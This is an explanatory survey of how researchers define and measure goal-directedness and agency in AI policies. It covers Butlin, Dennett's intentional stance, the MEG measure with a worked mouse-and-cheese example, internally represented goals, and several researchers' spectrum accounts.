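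Butlin replies that accounts based on what happens at the moment of choice have difficulty distinguishing AlexNet from a network that has learned to play Atari games, because neither does much reasoning before it responds. Unlike AlexNet, the game-playing network learned its button presses because of what they led to. This history also gives an agent something to succeed or fail at. Biologists often explain an organ's function by what natural selection preserved it for, and Butlin argues that learning from reward can give a whole system a goal in a similar way.

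This account explains well why a one-pass policy's behaviour seems to have a purpose, but it is less persuasive as a complete account of agency. The minimax player, which works out its moves from rules its programmer supplied, doesn't qualify as an agent, although it seemed to be the clearest case of trying to win. Nor does the chess transformer trained on Stockfish's scores. Butlin thinks agency develops gradually as learning explains more of what a system does. The stronger Leela network BT4, which learned mainly by imitating search, would therefore presumably start to become an agent during its two thousand steps of training on game results, even though those steps barely changed how well it played.

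Calling RL policies "agents" doesn't show that they think like agents. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* points out that researchers already used the word for policies in 1995, before deep learning, so they did not choose it because they had found that training produces agent-like thinking. Butlin's argument doesn't depend on the name, but it also doesn't establish anything about how a trained policy thinks.

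### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives less weight to a system's history and inner workings. His intentional stance is a strategy for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If someone can predict a chess program much better by assuming that it wants to win, they are justified in describing it that way, however it chooses its moves.

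MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. They begin with a goal, expressed as a utility function $U$ that gives each outcome a score. For each level of success at that goal, they find the most random policy that would achieve it. This produces a range of imaginary agents that pursue the goal with more or less skill and have no other tendencies. They then ask how well the best-fitting of these agents predicts the real policy, $\pi$, compared with random guessing:

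$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Here $\pi'$ ranges over the imaginary agents and $D$ over the real agent's decisions. For each decision, $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is the information available and $|D|$ is the number of options.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right. Getting the cheese scores 1 and missing it scores −1. The imaginary agents choose each direction with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is that direction's score and $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent pursues the goal.

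Suppose the real mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best fit is $\beta = \log 2$, which gives the two directions weights of 2 and ½, and therefore probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. The same calculation gives the following results for other mice:

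| Probability of moving towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always gets it, because knowing the goal helps equally in predicting either mouse's behaviour. Likewise, reversing the rules of noughts and crosses turns every win for the table into a loss but doesn't change its score, as long as the opponent plays the same way. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative for policies that do worse than chance, which would distinguish reliable losing from reliable winning.

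They also tested the measure in a small grid world, where the agent had to reach a goal while wind pushed it towards a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the policy more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the policy was still optimal, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When they searched over many possible goals instead of specifying one, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower goal predicted its route better.

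A standard objection to Dennett is that every pattern of behaviour fits some goal; a stone could have the goal of lying where it is. MEG partly avoids this by letting researchers exclude an agent's own actions from the goals they consider. Without this exclusion, any policy without randomness would get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does.

The result still depends on the goals and situations that researchers choose. On CoinRun's training levels, wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end of the level predict nearly the same behaviour. Only levels where the coin isn't at the end favour the second explanation. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the measure applies to a particular set of situations, and suggest that changing the environment might help to separate true goals from spurious ones. *Agency from a causal perspective* includes such changes in its definition,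 identifying an agent's goal by the changes in how the world works that the agent adapts to.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises more basic objections. In a grid without cheese, a mouse that wants cheese can't do better than one that wanders at random. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, every route serves the goal of reaching the black hole equally well. There is also no obvious limit to how precisely one should describe a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it, not an objective property of the system.

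The examples without cheese and with the black hole are less damaging than they seem. MEG is zero in both for every mouse, but MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal, so a score of zero means that the mouse's behaviour in that situation can't show what it wants. The problem of precision is harder, but experiments can reduce it. Feeding the mouse something else first, or swapping the cheese for another kind, could rule out some of the descriptions. The score depends on the chosen goal and environment, but not on anyone's opinion once those are fixed.

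Another difficulty is that a poor result can reflect a lack of ability. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues addressed this by estimating what a language model can do and calculating how well it would perform if it used those abilities fully. If a task has two independent steps and a model gets each right 80% of the time when tested on it alone, it should complete the whole task about 64% of the time. If it completes only 40%, it may not be making full use of its abilities. Arghal and colleagues report that Everitt's measure was distinct from performance and generalised across tasks. Their own comparison of a model's moves with its decoded map also allows for mistaken beliefs.

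None of these measures depends on whether an agent acts in one pass or after a long search. A lookup table that perfectly copies a planner gets the same score as the planner, as Dennett's approach implies it should.

### Goals represented inside the agent

Anyone who thinks the table and the planner differ has to say what the planner contains that the table lacks. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

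This account's clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with separate learned models of the current state, of how states change and of reward. At every step, it generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and estimates the reward. If the reward model represents desirable outcomes reliably, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals.

However, the definition doesn't require separate parts. A single network trained model-free could also qualify if it represented outcomes, predictions and plans in its parameters and activations. Ngo and colleagues considered it an open question how far existing model-free policies did so. The Sokoban network is a good candidate. Both the definition and the three conditions for planning that Bush and colleagues used concern what the network computes, not how many passes it takes.

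Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a network. Different systems could pursue the same goal in completely different ways, so there may be no common sign to look for. To illustrate, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to predict from each network's parameters which task it had learned, but their classifiers did no better than chance.

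This is weak evidence against the methods that worked on Sokoban, which don't require a goal to look the same in every network. Rajcic and Søgaard's other objection is harder to answer. A mouse may search for cheese while representing only something yellow, so its internal states alone may not determine what it is searching for. The same question arises about what the maze agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line was searching for in training, where the yellow line fit both a search for something yellow and a search for a line.

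Instead of a single test, Ngo earlier proposed six abilities that contribute to goal-directedness, each of which an agent can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Self-awareness:** It understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- **Planning:** It considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour.
- **Consequentialism:** It chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
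- **Scale:** It takes account of effects that are distant in space or time.
- **Coherence:** It is unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
- **Flexibility:** It adapts its plans when circumstances change.

Ngo also distinguishes the goals an agent has from the objectives its designers trained it for. On this view, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar were probably competent at winning their games without understanding what winning was or how their actions contributed to it. The commenter who found them fairly goal-directed was judging by their play. A list of abilities is compatible with both views, since an agent may be flexible in a game without being self-aware. But the list provides no way to weigh the abilities against one another, so two people could agree about everything a network does and still disagree about how goal-directed it is.

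Rohin Shah also thinks of goal-directedness as a spectrum. Shah cares most about whether one can predict an agent's behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. This adds a demand for generalisation to Dennett's approach. By this test, the minimax player is more goal-directed than the table, and one can tell without looking inside either, provided that the new circumstances include rules the table doesn't cover.

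Another AI researcher, Oliver Sourbut, separates deliberation from reaction. In deliberation, an agent proposes candidates, promotes or demotes them by some criterion, and turns the result into an action. Reaction is the limiting case with only one candidate. The robot that reads "step right" from its table is reacting. The chess transformer that scores every legal move is deliberating in Sourbut's sense, and so is a rat that compares two stored values, although neither predicts a sequence of events.

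Kumar and Kokotajlo's *P₂B* (2021) gives "planning" the broadest meaning. The post defines it as using a world model to predict the consequences of possible actions and then taking actions with good predicted consequences. It also includes anything relevantly similar, such as a collection of heuristics that usually gives the same results with less computation. A one-pass policy could therefore be a planner even if it consisted entirely of heuristics.

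Kumar and Kokotajlo concede that such broad definitions make some of their claims close to trivial, but defend them as a useful starting point for thinking about agency. In the comments, one reader objected that a table containing the best possible policy would have no way to improve its planning. Another replied that the post's definition counts anything that acts like a planner as a planner, including the table.

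According to a footnote in the post, a system that replaces calculation with heuristics may behave like a planner in fewer environments. The noughts-and-crosses table, for example, counts as a planner under the ordinary rules but stops behaving like one if someone reverses them.
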